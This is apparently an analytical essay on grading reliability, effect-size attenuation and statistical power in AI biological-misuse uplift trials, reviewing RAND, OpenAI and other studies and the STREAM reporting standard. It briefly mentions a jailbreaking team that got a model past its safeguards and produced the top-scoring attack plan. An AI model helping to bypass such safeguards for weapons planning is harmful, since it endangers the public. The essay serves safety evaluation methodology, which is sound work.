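Experts gained more than students, possibly for several reasons unrelated to grading. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, whereas the students had the standard version and spent a lot of time trying to get around its refusals. Some people in the AI arm never used the model. Their answers still count toward that arm's mean, as they should in a randomized comparison, but including them makes the measured uplift smaller than the uplift among people who used the model, however good the grading is.

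### A panel of eight

Mouton and colleagues asked teams of three researchers to plan a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model identified as LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. These 12 main teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. Three more teams, all with an LLM, worked on the third scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs. The other was skilled at jailbreaking, or getting a model to bypass its safeguards.

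Four biology experts scored each plan's biological feasibility and four security experts scored its operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The study's main outcome, viability, is the geometric mean of the two groups' average scores, which is the square root of their product.

Within each field, the same four graders scored all 12 main plans (a crossed design), so the appropriate coefficient is a consistency ICC for the average of four graders. Biology and security need separate ICCs because different people scored them. Mouton and colleagues had the data to calculate both, since they collected every grader's initial scores before the panel met.

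Neither the report by Mouton and colleagues nor its endnotes contains an agreement coefficient. They write that the graders were "initially in general agreement on most of the cases" and that discussion led to only modest changes. They give this as a reason for future studies to save time by discussing only major discrepancies.

"General agreement" could describe quite different amounts of noise. Across the 12 main plans, the pooled SD of viability scores within the LLM and internet-only arms was about 0.89. If each grader's residual disagreement had an SD of 1.5 points, as in the example trial, the reliability of the viability scores would have been about 0.65. With a residual SD of 0.75, it would have been about 0.91. Both figures assume that the graders' errors were independent and treat the geometric mean as an ordinary average. A panel member could reasonably call either situation general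 agreement on a 9-point scale.

The geometric mean also gives some disagreements more weight than others. In the third scenario, the LLM A team's plan averaged 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, for a viability of 2.37. If the graders used whole numbers, three of them gave the biology a 1 and the fourth gave it a 2. One extra point from one biologist would have raised the plan's viability by 0.23. For a plan that averaged 3 on both dimensions, the same change would have added 0.12. A reader who had an ICC for each dimension would still need the individual scores to calculate the reliability of the viability score exactly.

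Experts can agree on a total score and still disagree about the reasons for it. Mouton and colleagues note that two plans may both score 4.00 for biology because of very different flaws, and they suggest dividing the two broad criteria into narrower ones. Narrower criteria would also show which parts of a plan the experts found hard to judge.

The report does not mention blinding. Two graders came from RAND and two from Gryphon Scientific, the same organizations that supplied all 45 team members. Some graders may therefore have known the people whose plans they were scoring, and perhaps which resources those people had. When a panel discusses every plan aloud, one grader who knows which arm a team was in could influence the others.

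### RAND's result and the effect of discussion

The plans from the eight main LLM teams scored 0.22 points lower for viability than those from the four internet-only teams (p = 0.64). Recalculating the test from the published scores, without assuming equal variances, gives the same p-value and a 95% confidence interval from −1.25 to +0.80. The result is compatible with a sizeable benefit from AI or a larger loss. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of significance may be due to the small sample.

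The combined score also hides differences between the two dimensions and the two models. LLM teams scored 0.75 points lower on biology but 0.31 higher on operations. Viability scores were 0.12 points higher with LLM A and 0.56 lower with LLM B. None of these differences was significant. Chat logs and interviews suggested that LLM A had refused many detailed questions and that checking LLM B's answers had slowed some teams down, so the study might have found no benefit even with perfect grading.

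All these figures come from scores that the graders revised after a two-day meeting. The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions, hear one another's reasons and then revise. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest score spoke first, then the one who had given the highest, then the others. Each expert then submitted a final score.

This process lowered scores by an average of more than 0.50 points, over twice the measured difference between the arms. An equal reduction in both arms would leave the comparison unchanged, but the report gives no breakdown by arm. If discussion had lowered the LLM plans' scores by 0.60 points and the internet-only plans' scores by 0.30, the average reduction across the 12 main plans would have been 0.50, and the LLM plans would have been 0.08 points ahead before the meeting. Nothing in the report suggests that this happened,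 but the initial scores would show whether it did.

The lower scores may have been more accurate. A single mistake can make a plan fail, so if one biologist notices a fatal flaw that three colleagues missed, those colleagues ought to change their minds. Hearing the harshest view first may also have led the panel to lower its scores. The average reduction is consistent with both explanations.

Discussion can also spread an error that averaging would have diluted. If one expert persuades the other three to deduct a point by mistake, the final scores may agree more closely than the initial ones even though their average is further from the true score. The initial scores give a valid ICC for grading without discussion. To measure the reliability of grading with discussion, researchers would need a second panel to grade and discuss the same plans separately.

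The jailbreaking team's plan had the highest viability score, 5.24. Because the team started and finished late, only two biology experts and two operations experts scored its plan, and they did so without the formal discussion. Subtracting half a point from both of the plan's feasibility scores would lower its viability to 4.74, below the 5.11 of the LLM A team in the second scenario. The plan may therefore have ranked first because of how it was graded.

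Even after this adjustment, the jailbreaking team would be 1.17 points ahead of the internet-only team in its own scenario. Mouton and colleagues attribute that team's success to careful reading of the academic literature, and they conclude that team composition appeared to matter more than LLM access. The adjusted scores are still consistent with that interpretation, although the interpretation is based on very few teams. If team composition does matter this much, better grading would have improved the study only modestly. With a reliability of 0.65, removing all grader noise would have narrowed the confidence interval by about a fifth.

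### Scores that do not depend on a panel

In five of the eight benchmarks used by Zhang and colleagues, participants select one or more answers from a list. Comparing their selections with a key gives the same score every time, so grader disagreement can't reduce d on these tasks. The other three benchmarks require a short written answer or long, more open-ended tasks. Whether they add grading noise to the study depends on how each was scored.

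McCaslin and colleagues point out that even multiple-choice tests can contain mistakes, and that overly strict marking, such as rejecting an answer in different units, can hide real ability. A wrong answer key penalizes correct answers in both arms. Suppose the key is wrong for one question in ten, those questions are no harder than the rest, and nobody picks the mistaken answer. Both arms then lose a tenth of their measured accuracy, so the raw gap between them also shrinks by a tenth, but a ratio such as the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues report stays the same. Rescoring the answers with the same key would not reveal the problem, just as comparing graders cannot reveal an error they all make.

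An estimate can be imprecise even with a fixed key. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 4.16 runs from 2.63 to 6.87. Only ten people, all from outside science and engineering, completed the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between the AI and control conditions. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did the coding and agentic tasks, usually one task each. Agentic tasks have many steps, and a model can also attempt them on its own with software tools. With so few people on the written tasks, the choice of participants could considerably affect the results.

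Zhang and colleagues did use judgment to study how participants worked with the models. They had LLM annotators, blinded to condition, label free-text responses, and they cataloged 28 kinds of behavior, such as deferring to a model's answer. Annotators can disagree about such labels, but the labels are separate from the scores on the five selectable-answer benchmarks.

A laboratory trial can measure a physical outcome, such as whether a culture grew, which removes most of the need for experts to judge whether a step worked. Many practitioners who spoke to McCaslin and colleagues were highly doubtful that planning an attack on paper is a good proxy for a realistic threat. But if one participant in a laboratory trial contaminates a shared workstation, the next person's experiment may fail too. Their results are then correlated, much as scores from one severe grader are, and a standard error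 that assumes independent results no longer applies. For safety, participants may also have to make a harmless substitute for the dangerous agent. The substitute may be easier or harder to produce, so researchers must still judge how far success with it applies to the real threat.

### What a reporting standard asks for

Graded trials can affect how a company releases a model. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons in trials with novices for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and that this contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. McCaslin and colleagues caution that the Claude 4 trial may have limited value if outsiders cannot examine its methods. Zhang and colleagues criticize previous uplift studies for samples as small as 8 to 10 participants. In a graded trial with four submissions per arm, a two-point error on one submission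 moves the arm's mean by half a point, so readers of a very small trial have particular reason to ask about the grading.

STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, shows what a fuller account of grading might contain. Its first version has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Each criterion earns one point for full compliance and half a point for meeting the minimum. Three of them cover open-ended answers graded by people:

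| Subject | Minimum | Additional information for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | Qualifications and institutional affiliation | Number of graders and how the developer recruited them |
| Process | Instructions or rubric, and whether grading was blind | Number of independent graders per item and how they resolved disagreements |
| Agreement | Whether agreement was high | A suitable statistic, or a description in words if no statistic is suitable |

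Under these criteria, RAND might get half a point for the phrase "general agreement", while OpenAI would get no points for agreement from its account of confirmation. Neither study violated the standard, which was published later and whose stated scope does not include uplift studies. But the minimum requirement has a weakness, because a developer can meet it by calling agreement high without giving readers a value of R to put into a formula.

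Under STREAM's separate criteria for automated graders, developers should identify the model, describe its instructions and say whether they compared its scores with those of people or another automated grader. In McCaslin and colleagues' example wording, three experts independently grade a random 10% of responses, and their average Spearman correlation with the automated grader is about 0.8. OpenAI could have reported its own automated check in this way.

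Another piece of sample wording would be risky to copy in a trial. In it, three blinded graders discuss any question on which their scores differ and drop the question if they cannot reach a consensus, which excludes 7% of responses. That may be reasonable when testing a model on a benchmark. In an uplift trial, though, graders may disagree more often about submissions from one arm, for instance because AI-assisted plans combine fluent writing with unusual errors. Dropping the disputed plans would then remove more from the AI arm than from the control arm, and the remaining groups would no longer differ only by chance. Computing agreement after the exclusions would also overstate how well the graders agreed. Averaging the original scores avoids both problems.

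An appendix to STREAM gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It covers task design, recruitment, control groups and participants' skill with AI. It asks researchers to explain why they chose their measurement instruments and what their study had enough power to detect, and it recommends established guidelines for clinical trials. It does not ask them to report agreement between graders.

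The advice on power nearly requires studies to report grader agreement, however. Researchers can calculate the difference in rubric points their trial could detect from the observed scores alone, but they also need the reliability of those scores to say how large a true standardized effect the trial might have missed.

### Reasons for withholding details

OpenAI did not publish its full tasks or rubrics because they could spread dangerous information. It designed each task around a different process and biological agent so that nobody could combine the answers into a method for making one weapon. It also limited the number of participants, partly because every new trial exposes more people to this information. Mouton and colleagues did not name the LLMs, so that individual examples would not mislead readers about a particular model's risk, and they left out details that could help an attacker.

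These are good reasons to withhold the content of a plan or rubric, but not an agreement coefficient, which reveals nothing about how to carry out an attack. The hazard does make a coefficient harder to obtain, because each additional grader is another person who reads the material. Qualified graders are also scarce and expensive. But OpenAI already had a second expert checking the answers, so it had taken on some of that exposure and expense.

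When explaining a disagreement between graders would reveal something dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement about them. The institute could then read the disputed answers and judge whether the graders had disagreed about something important. The scores themselves would rarely need such protection. RAND's initial scores for the 14 plans that the panel discussed amount to 112 numbers, which could be published in a table without describing any of the plans.

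## Converting grader agreement into the loss of measured effect size

Random grader error shrinks a trial's standardized effect, d. The observed d is the true d multiplied by √R, where R is the trial's reliability. This follows from the model of a single score.

### Deriving the attenuation formula

In that model, the variance of the scores within an arm is the sum of the variances for true differences, severity and residual disagreement:

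SD² = σₜ² + σₛ² + σₑ²

Since R is σₜ² / SD²,

SD = σₜ / √R

Severity and residual disagreement average zero, so the expected scores in the two arms are still μ₁ and μ₀. Dividing their difference by the SD gives

observed d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / (σₜ / √R) = √R × (μ₁ − μ₀) / σₜ = √R × true d

In the example trial, the measured effect size is √0.5 × 0.67 = 0.47. Dividing the one-point uplift by the SD of the graded scores gives the same answer, 1 / √(2.25 + 2.25) = 1 / 2.12 = 0.47.

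Here R is the coefficient that suits the trial's grading design, such as the consistency ICC for a crossed trial.

The formula adapts one that Spearman (1904) derived for correlations in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things*. The measured correlation between two error-prone variables equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of each variable's reliability. In a randomized trial, one variable is the assigned arm, which researchers know exactly, so only the reliability of the scores enters the formula. This holds even if some people in the AI arm never open the chatbot, because the trial compares the groups as assigned. *Classical Measurement Errors*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, derives the version for d in the same way as above.

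| R | Share of d that remains (√R) | Loss | Observed d if the true d is 0.67 | Factor that undoes the loss (1/√R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 45% | 0.37 | 1.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 37% | 0.42 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 29% | 0.47 | 1.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 23% | 0.52 | 1.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 16% | 0.56 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 11% | 0.60 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 5% | 0.63 | 1.05 |

Because of the square root, the trial's standardized effect shrinks by 29%, not 50%, when half the variance in scores is noise. Recruiting more participants does not recover the loss. In *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data*, Spearman (1910) repeated about his own formula that a longer series of measurements does not reduce the distortion. A very large version of the example trial would precisely estimate an effect of 0.47, although the true effect is 0.67.

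The loss can also change how people describe a result. By a common convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so grading noise alone moves the example from above 0.5 to below it. Baguley (2009), in *Standardized or simple effect size*, advises against using these labels.

### Random error and the difference in points

Random grader error does not shrink the expected difference in rubric points. Ackerman, Siddique and Stuart (2020), in *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction*, give a general rule for randomized trials whose outcomes contain error. They had trials of diet and exercise in mind, where participants report their own behavior, but the rule applies equally to graded plans:

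bias in the raw difference = mean error in the AI arm − mean error in the control arm

If grader error averages zero in both arms, it does not bias the measured uplift in points, even when the errors vary more in one arm. Suppose AI-assisted plans are harder to judge, so residual disagreement has an SD of 2 points in the AI arm and 1.5 in the control arm. The expected uplift in the example trial is still one point, but the observed d falls to 0.43.

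Random grading errors do not systematically shrink effects reported in points. In the OpenAI study, such errors make the experts' accuracy gain of 0.88 points less certain, but they give no reason to think that the real gain was larger, so multiplying 0.88 by 1.41 to correct for unreliable grading would be a mistake.

Reliability matters when the 0.88-point gain is converted into a standardized effect. If the accuracy scores had an SD of 2 within each arm, the observed d would be 0.44. The true d would be 0.62 with a reliability of 0.5 and 0.49 with a reliability of 0.8. The gain in points is the same in both cases, and the true effects differ only because the two reliabilities imply different amounts of real variation between participants.

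The distortion is worse in comparisons between studies. Suppose two trials test different models using the same rubric and participants from the same population, and in both the real uplift is one point and the true scores have an SD of 1.5. If the scores have a reliability of 0.4 in the first trial and 0.8 in the second, the expected values of d are 0.42 and 0.60, so the second model appears to provide 41% more uplift than the first. The raw differences would correctly show no gap between the models. Hunter and Schmidt (2000) raise this problem for meta-analysis. They argue that reliability nearly always varies from study to study, so standardized effects will usually differ even when the true effects are the same.

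Differences in design have a similar effect. When each participant works both with and without AI, analysts may divide the average gain by the SD of the individual gains rather than the SD of the scores. Baguley warns that d from this kind of paired analysis is typically much higher than d from separate groups. Readers therefore need to know which SD a study used before they can attribute a difference in d to the models or the graders.

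### Errors that change the difference in points

If a true score is defined as the average over an unlimited panel, grader errors must average zero. *Classical Measurement Errors* contrasts this with a realist definition, in which the true score is a property of the thing measured and the zero average is only an assumption. Someone assessing risk wants to know how good the plans really are, and the difference in points can be wrong about that even when it matches what an unlimited panel would find.

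Grading errors can shrink the measured difference between arms when plans fall near the bottom or top of a rubric's scale, because graders can't give scores outside it. Suppose the lowest possible score is 1, every control plan deserves a 1, every AI-assisted plan deserves a 2, and graders are equally likely to err by two points in either direction. The control plans get 3 or 1, for an average of 2, and the AI-assisted plans get 4 or 1, for an average of 2.5, so a real uplift of one point is measured as half a point. The same errors also halve the uplift at the top of a 10-point scale, where plans that deserve 9 and 10 get averages of 8.5 and 9.

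In this example, the floor halves the gap in points, but d falls by only about a fifth because the floor also reduces the spread of scores. It lowers the pooled SD from 2 to 1.27 and the observed d from 0.5 to 0.39. The formula with √R does not describe this loss, because the floor gives low-quality plans more upward error than downward error, so the errors no longer average zero.

Such limits could have affected OpenAI's study. The low innovation scores left little room for a control group to do worse. Very few people scored 9 or 10 for accuracy on any task except ideation, so a ceiling is a plausible concern only there. The rule that a missed preliminary step forfeits the points for later ones could also have held scores down. OpenAI reasoned that failure at a basic step would prevent success later, which is sensible if the score is meant to track success. But a participant who missed a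 basic step would get no credit for later steps that improved with GPT-4's help, and the measured uplift would exclude that improvement.

Graders who are unsure may avoid extreme scores, which also shrinks the difference between the arms. If they move every score 30% of the way toward 5.5, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 10, the control mean of 5 becomes 5.15 and the AI mean of 6 becomes 5.85, so the uplift falls from 1 point to 0.7.

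The effect on d depends on whether the residual errors shrink by 30% along with the true scores. If they do, the difference and the SD are both 30% smaller and the observed d is still 0.47. If the errors keep their SD of 1.5 points while the true SD shrinks from 1.5 to 1.05, reliability drops to 0.33 and the observed d to 0.38. Dividing by √0.33 brings d back to 0.67, but the scores can't be used to recover the 0.3 points lost from the raw difference. Points are therefore not always the safer unit, because uniform compression of the scale shrinks the raw difference but leaves the corrected d unchanged.

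Grading error that differs between the arms can raise or lower the measured uplift. If graders give AI-assisted plans an undeserved half point for length and fluency, the measured uplift in the example trial is 1.5 points. The observed d is then 0.71, slightly above the true 0.67, because the bias more than offsets the attenuation. If graders instead deduct half a point for a style they associate with chatbots, the measured uplift is 0.5 points and d is 0.24.

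A small grading bias can account for much of a modest measured uplift. If graders gave the AI arm of OpenAI's study an average of 0.4 undeserved points for completeness because its answers were longer, that would account for about half of the experts' 0.82-point gain and almost all of the students' 0.41-point gain.

Some differential errors are peculiar to one grader and can be found by comparing the uplift each grader measures. Suppose the true uplift is 1 point, but one expert likes long answers and measures 1.5, while another dislikes them and measures 0.5. A trial that used only one of them would be off by half a point, in a direction that depends on which expert it used. A consistency ICC calculated separately within each arm will not reveal the problem, because it removes each grader's average level in that arm.

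Measuring an error that all the graders make requires outside evidence. In nutrition research, a validation study records both what people say they ate and a biological measure of what they actually ate. Comparing the two shows the average error. Such studies usually cover only people who have not had the intervention, so Ackerman and colleagues describe estimating the error in the control condition and then trying a range of plausible errors for the treated group. In the example trial, an analyst who thinks that graders might underrate or overrate AI-assisted plans by up to half a point relative to control plans would report an uplift of 0.5 to 1.5 points, before allowing for chance.

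Grading error measured on one set of submissions may not apply to another. Ackerman and colleagues show that a correction goes wrong when the error depends on a characteristic whose average differs between the validation sample and the trial. For example, if graders add 0.1 points for every 100 words, and the validation answers are on average 300 words longer than the trial's control answers, the estimated control error will be 0.3 points too high.

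### When nearly all submissions are poor

Misuse tasks are hard, and most participants may produce plans that clearly fail. The graders can then be almost unanimous and still have low reliability. Suppose two graders score ten weak plans on a 10-point scale:

| Grader A | Grader B | Number of plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

The graders never differ by more than a point, and they agree that every plan is close to worthless. Yet the consistency ICC is 0.20, because the residual disagreement (SD 0.47 points) is larger than the estimated spread in true scores (SD 0.24 points). The eight points on the scale that no grader used don't affect the ICC.

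An R of 0.20 means that the observed d is only 45% of the true d. If AI access raised scores by 0.2 points among plans like these, the true d would be 0.85 and the observed d 0.38, so an effect usually labeled large would appear small. But the 0.2-point gain might only mean that very bad plans became slightly less bad, which matters far more than either value of d when deciding whether a model is dangerous.

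Low reliability in this setting therefore shows that the experts' scores cannot distinguish these particular plans from one another, which does not mean that the experts cannot judge plans. If the difference between weak and very weak plans matters for the risk, researchers need tasks or rubric levels that separate them.

### Whether to correct the observed effect

Since random error multiplies d by √R, an analyst can divide by √R to estimate the true effect:

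corrected d = observed d / √R

For the example trial, the correction gives 0.47 / 0.71 = 0.67. Baguley credits this form of the correction to Bobko, Roth and Bobko (2001) and notes that few researchers use such corrections outside meta-analysis.

The main argument for correction is that a standardized effect should describe how AI access changes people's work, not how noisily a particular panel scored it. In the comparison of two trials above, dividing 0.42 by √0.4 and 0.60 by √0.8 gives about 0.67 both times, and the spurious difference between the models disappears. *Obtaining Unbiased Results in Meta-Analysis* argues more generally that ignoring measurement error can lead to wrong conclusions about both the average effect and how much effects vary between studies.

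The correction divides both the estimate and its confidence limits by √R, so the interval widens by the same factor as the estimate increases. With 25 submissions per arm and an observed d of 0.47, the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 1.03. If R is known exactly, the corrected estimate is 0.67, with an interval from −0.13 to 1.46. The evidence is no stronger after correction, because both intervals include zero and the p-value for the original comparison is unchanged.

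In practice R is an estimate, and an error in it carries over to the corrected effect. If the true reliability is 0.5, a pilot estimate of 0.3 gives a corrected d of 0.86, and an estimate of 0.7 gives 0.56. The correction can also be wrong because R was calculated from the wrong scores. Using the reliability of a four-grader average for a trial with one grader per submission makes the correction too small. Calculating reliability from both arms pooled together has the same effect. With a three-point uplift in the example trial, the pooled reliability of 0.67 gives a corrected d of 1.73, when the true d is 2.0.

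Researchers who have only the pooled reliability can avoid that mistake. *Classical Measurement Errors* recommends converting d to a correlation between arm and score, dividing that correlation by the square root of the pooled reliability, and converting the result back to d. For the original one-point uplift, the pooled reliability is 0.526 and the correlation is 0.229. The corrected correlation is 0.316, which gives a d of 0.67.

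Shared error is a more serious objection, because a coefficient based on agreement between graders cannot account for it. Suppose that a third of the apparent true variance in the example trial, 0.75 out of 2.25, comes from the graders' shared preference for long answers, which is unrelated to quality. The one-point uplift is then a d of 0.82 relative to the real spread of quality, so the corrected value of 0.67 is too low. If the same preference also gives the AI arm an extra half point, the corrected value is 1.0, which is too high. *Artifacts and Bias in Effect Sizes*, another online textbook chapter, justifies the correction on the grounds that effect sizes are attenuated by nondifferential error, meaning error that, unlike this extra half point, does not depend on the arm.

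Attenuation describes the average result across trials, so a single small trial can still overestimate the effect. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (Bynum, Perrett and colleagues, 2026) cites Loken and Gelman's (2017) finding that ignoring measurement error can often lead to larger estimates, particularly in small samples. With 25 submissions per arm, the example trial needs an observed d of about 0.57 to reach p < 0.05 in a two-sided test, which is more than the expected 0.47. Correcting 0.57 for attenuation gives 0.80, which is further from the true 0.67 than the uncorrected figure. Readers who see only published, significant results should therefore be wary of correcting them upward.

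The remaining objection is that d isn't needed to describe a single trial. For most purposes, Baguley prefers the simple difference in original units, with a confidence interval and enough descriptive statistics for others to calculate what they need. A two-point shift on a familiar scale is easy to interpret, whereas a d of 0.25 might be a large shift in noisy data or a small one in uniform data. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* traces this criticism to the statistician John Tukey, who in 1969 could think of "only bad reasons" for preferring correlations to unstandardized regression coefficients. If researchers do report a standardized effect, Baguley prefers the corrected version, reported alongside the simple difference.

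This order of preference suits uplift trials. A difference in points is usually what a developer wants to know about one model, especially when the rubric defines what a one-point gain means. A corrected d is more useful for comparing trials that used different rubrics or panels, if the reliability estimates are sound and grading errors do not favor one arm. Baguley also mentions expressing the difference as a percentage of the scale's range, which requires no SD. OpenAI's 0.88 points on a scale from 1 to 10 would be a gain of about 10%, and the RAND study's drop of 0.22 points on a scale from 1 to 9 would be a loss of about 3%. However, a tenth of one rubric's range may represent much more progress toward a workable plan than a tenth of another's.

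## Calculating power when grades are noisy

A planner who knows the reliability of the grading can work out how many extra participants the noise will cost. For two arms of equal size, the number of submissions needed in each is approximately

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here z₁ depends on the significance threshold and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 0.05. The value of z₂ depends on the desired power and is 0.84 for 80%, so the numerator is 2 × 2.80² = 15.7. The d in the formula is the observed one, which is √R times the true d. Squaring it puts R in the denominator:

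n = 15.7 / (R × true d²) = (n with perfect grading) / R

In the example trial, the true d is 0.67. With perfect grading, n is 15.7 / 0.444 = 35.3, which rounds up to 36 participants per arm. With a reliability of 0.5, n is 70.6, which rounds up to 71. If the researchers still recruit only 36 per arm, the expected difference between the arms is 2.0 standard errors, barely above the 1.96 required for significance, and power is about 52%.

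| R | Participants per arm for 80% power | Power with 36 per arm | Smallest true d detectable with 25 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 36 | 81% | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 77% | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 45 | 72% | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 51 | 66% | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 59 | 59% | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 71 | 52% | 1.12 |
| 0.4 | 89 | 43% | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 118 | 34% | 1.45 |

The first two columns of results assume a true d of 0.67, and "detectable" in the last column means detectable with 80% power. All the figures use the normal distribution, which treats the SD of the scores as known. A t-test estimates the SD from the data, so it needs about one more participant per arm (37 and 72 instead of 36 and 71). The correction matters more in very small trials.

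Medical Algorithms' *handling random measurement error in an outcome variable* applies the same rule to clinical studies, dividing the number of subjects by the reliability coefficient. This works because, as *Random measurement error and regression dilution bias* explains, random error in an outcome widens the confidence interval, and a larger sample narrows it again. More participants restore power but do not undo attenuation or remove an error that favors one arm. For such an error, *Measurement Error in Continuous Endpoints in Randomised Trials* (2018) recommends an external calibration sample, which works like the validation studies in nutrition research. The weaker the association between the error-prone measurement and the accurate one, the larger this sample must be.

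### Avoiding a double correction

The 1/R rule applies only when the calculation starts from a true effect size. If it starts from a difference in points and the SD of real grades, that SD already includes the graders' noise. In the example trial, an uplift of one point and an observed SD of 2.12 give n = 15.7 × 2.12² / 1² = 71 per arm. Also dividing by R = 0.5 would count the noise twice and needlessly double the trial to 142 per arm.

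An effect size d from a published trial already reflects that trial's grading noise, so the planner needs to adjust only for the difference in reliability between the published scores and the new ones. If the published scores had a reliability of 0.8 and the new grading will have 0.5, the new trial needs 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times the number of participants calculated from the published d.

### The cost of extra participants

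Perkins, Wyatt and Bartko (2000), in *Penny-wise and pound-foolish*, modeled how rater reliability affects the sample size needed in clinical trials and how much money better ratings could save. They point out that adding subjects to compensate for measurement error raises costs and exposes more people to the risks of the study. In misuse trials, the added risk is that more people see hazardous material. By the 1/R rule, raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 cuts the required sample by 22%.

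Woolf, Pedder and colleagues argue in *Silence is golden, but my measures still see* that cheap, noisy outcome measures can be more cost-effective than gold standards in large, simple trials, because the savings pay for more participants. Under the 1/R rule, the cost of reaching a given power is proportional to the cost per participant, including grading, divided by the reliability R. Switching from grading with a reliability of 0.8 to grading with a reliability of 0.5 therefore saves money only if it cuts the total cost per participant by more than 37.5%.

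Misuse trials with long tasks are unlikely to meet that condition. Each main team in the RAND study could spend up to 240 hours on its plan, so even very cheap grading would have saved only a small part of the cost per plan. Noisier grading could be the better choice in a trial where participants spend an hour answering short questions.

### What 25 participants per arm can detect

With 25 participants per arm, as in each of OpenAI's two cohorts, a trial has 80% power only if the expected observed d is at least 0.79, or 0.81 with the t correction. At a reliability of 0.5, the true d must then be at least about 1.12, or 1.14 with the correction. AI access would have to add about 1.7 points on the example trial's rubric to produce an effect that large.

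An observed d of 0.57 is enough for significance in a trial of this size, but the expected d must be higher, at 0.79, to produce a significant result reliably. This is because observed effects vary around their expected value. If the expected d were exactly 0.57, roughly half of such trials would observe a smaller effect and find nothing significant.

OpenAI's Bonferroni correction made detection harder still. If it covered all 50 one-sided tests, it raised z₁ from 1.64 to 3.09. For the example trial's effect, 80% power would then require these numbers per arm:

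| | One test at p < 0.05 | 50 tests, each at p < 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect grading | 28 | 70 |
| R = 0.5 | 56 | 140 |

Correcting for 50 tests multiplies the required sample size by 2.5, and halving the reliability doubles it, for a combined factor of five. With 25 participants per arm, the corrected test has 80% power to detect an observed d of about 1.2, which corresponds to a true d of about 1.7 at a reliability of 0.5. If OpenAI's grading was only moderately reliable, its null result on the individual tasks is therefore weak evidence against a true d of 0.67, or even 1.0.

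Researchers can avoid most of this loss of power by naming one primary outcome before the trial starts. Total accuracy would have been a good choice for OpenAI. An analyst who picks the primary outcome after seeing all 50 comparisons loses the correction's protection against false positives.

### RAND's power

Mouton and colleagues conclude that their sample could have detected a change in viability of about 1.0 point, and that detecting the measured difference of 0.22 would require a sample ten times larger. Readers can check both figures using the published team scores.

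The viability scores have a variance of 0.340 among the four internet-only teams and 0.990 among the eight main LLM teams. The standard error of the difference is therefore

SE = √(0.340/4 + 0.990/8) = 0.457

With ten times as many teams and the same variances, it would fall to 0.457 / √10 = 0.144. A difference of 0.22 would then give a t of about 1.5, still short of significance, and power would be only about a third. For 80% power, the sample would have to grow by a factor of

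(2.80 × 0.457 / 0.22)² ≈ 34

That is about 408 plans, from more than 1,200 participants. The tenfold estimate is too low by a factor of more than three.

RAND's two figures also conflict with each other. The smallest detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so if 12 teams can detect 1.0 point, 120 teams can detect 0.32. Getting from 1.0 to 0.22 takes a sample about 21 times as large, however RAND defined "detect".

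The figure of 1.0 is about right for the smallest observed difference that would have been significant. With so few teams, the t-test requires a difference of 2.24 standard errors, or 1.02 points. But if AI access really changed viability by 1.0 point, the study would have had only about a 50% chance of finding a significant difference. For 80% power, the true change would have had to be about 1.4 points, which corresponds to an observed d of 1.6. The true d would then be about 2.0 if the reliability was 0.65, or 1.7 if it was 0.91, the two values calculated earlier from assumed levels of grader noise.

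Differences between scenarios account for about half of the variation in viability within the arms, since the second scenario was easier than the others. Comparing teams only with others in the same scenario removes this variation, but the standard error is still 0.46. The simpler test already had a fairly small standard error because the four internet-only scores happened to be close together. Therefore, neither analysis supports the tenfold estimate.

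Better grading would not have given the study enough power. At a reliability of 0.65, removing all grader noise would only reduce the required multiple of the sample size from 34 to 22.

Calculations based on the measured 0.22 are useful for checking RAND's claim but not very useful for judging whether the study was sensitive enough. In *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, Tanboga (2026) warns against calculating power after a trial from the effect it observed, because the answer only restates the p-value. A result with p at the threshold has an "observed power" of about 50%, regardless of the sample size.

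Tanboga instead compares the confidence interval with the smallest effect that would matter in practice, which researchers should choose in advance. RAND's interval for the effect of LLM access runs from −1.25 to +0.80 points. The difference is not statistically significant, but what the study shows depends on the smallest uplift that matters. If that is one point, the interval excludes it, at least as measured by these graders, but if it is half a point, the study is inconclusive.

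### Why higher reliability can mean lower power

The 1/R rule compares different ways of grading the same submissions, so a trial with a higher ICC than another does not necessarily have more power. ICC can also be high because participants differ widely in skill, and those differences make uplift harder to detect.

Suppose AI access adds one point in four versions of the example trial, each with 36 participants per arm:

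| Version | SD of true scores | SD of residual disagreement | R | Observed d | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 52% |
| Better grading | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 72% |
| More varied participants | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 24% |
| More uniform participants | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 72% |

Better grading raises reliability to 0.8 and power to 72%. More varied participants also raise reliability to 0.8, but power falls to 24%. With more uniform participants, reliability is only 0.2, yet power is also 72%. This is because power for a given difference in points depends on the sum of the participant and grading variances, whereas reliability depends on their ratio.

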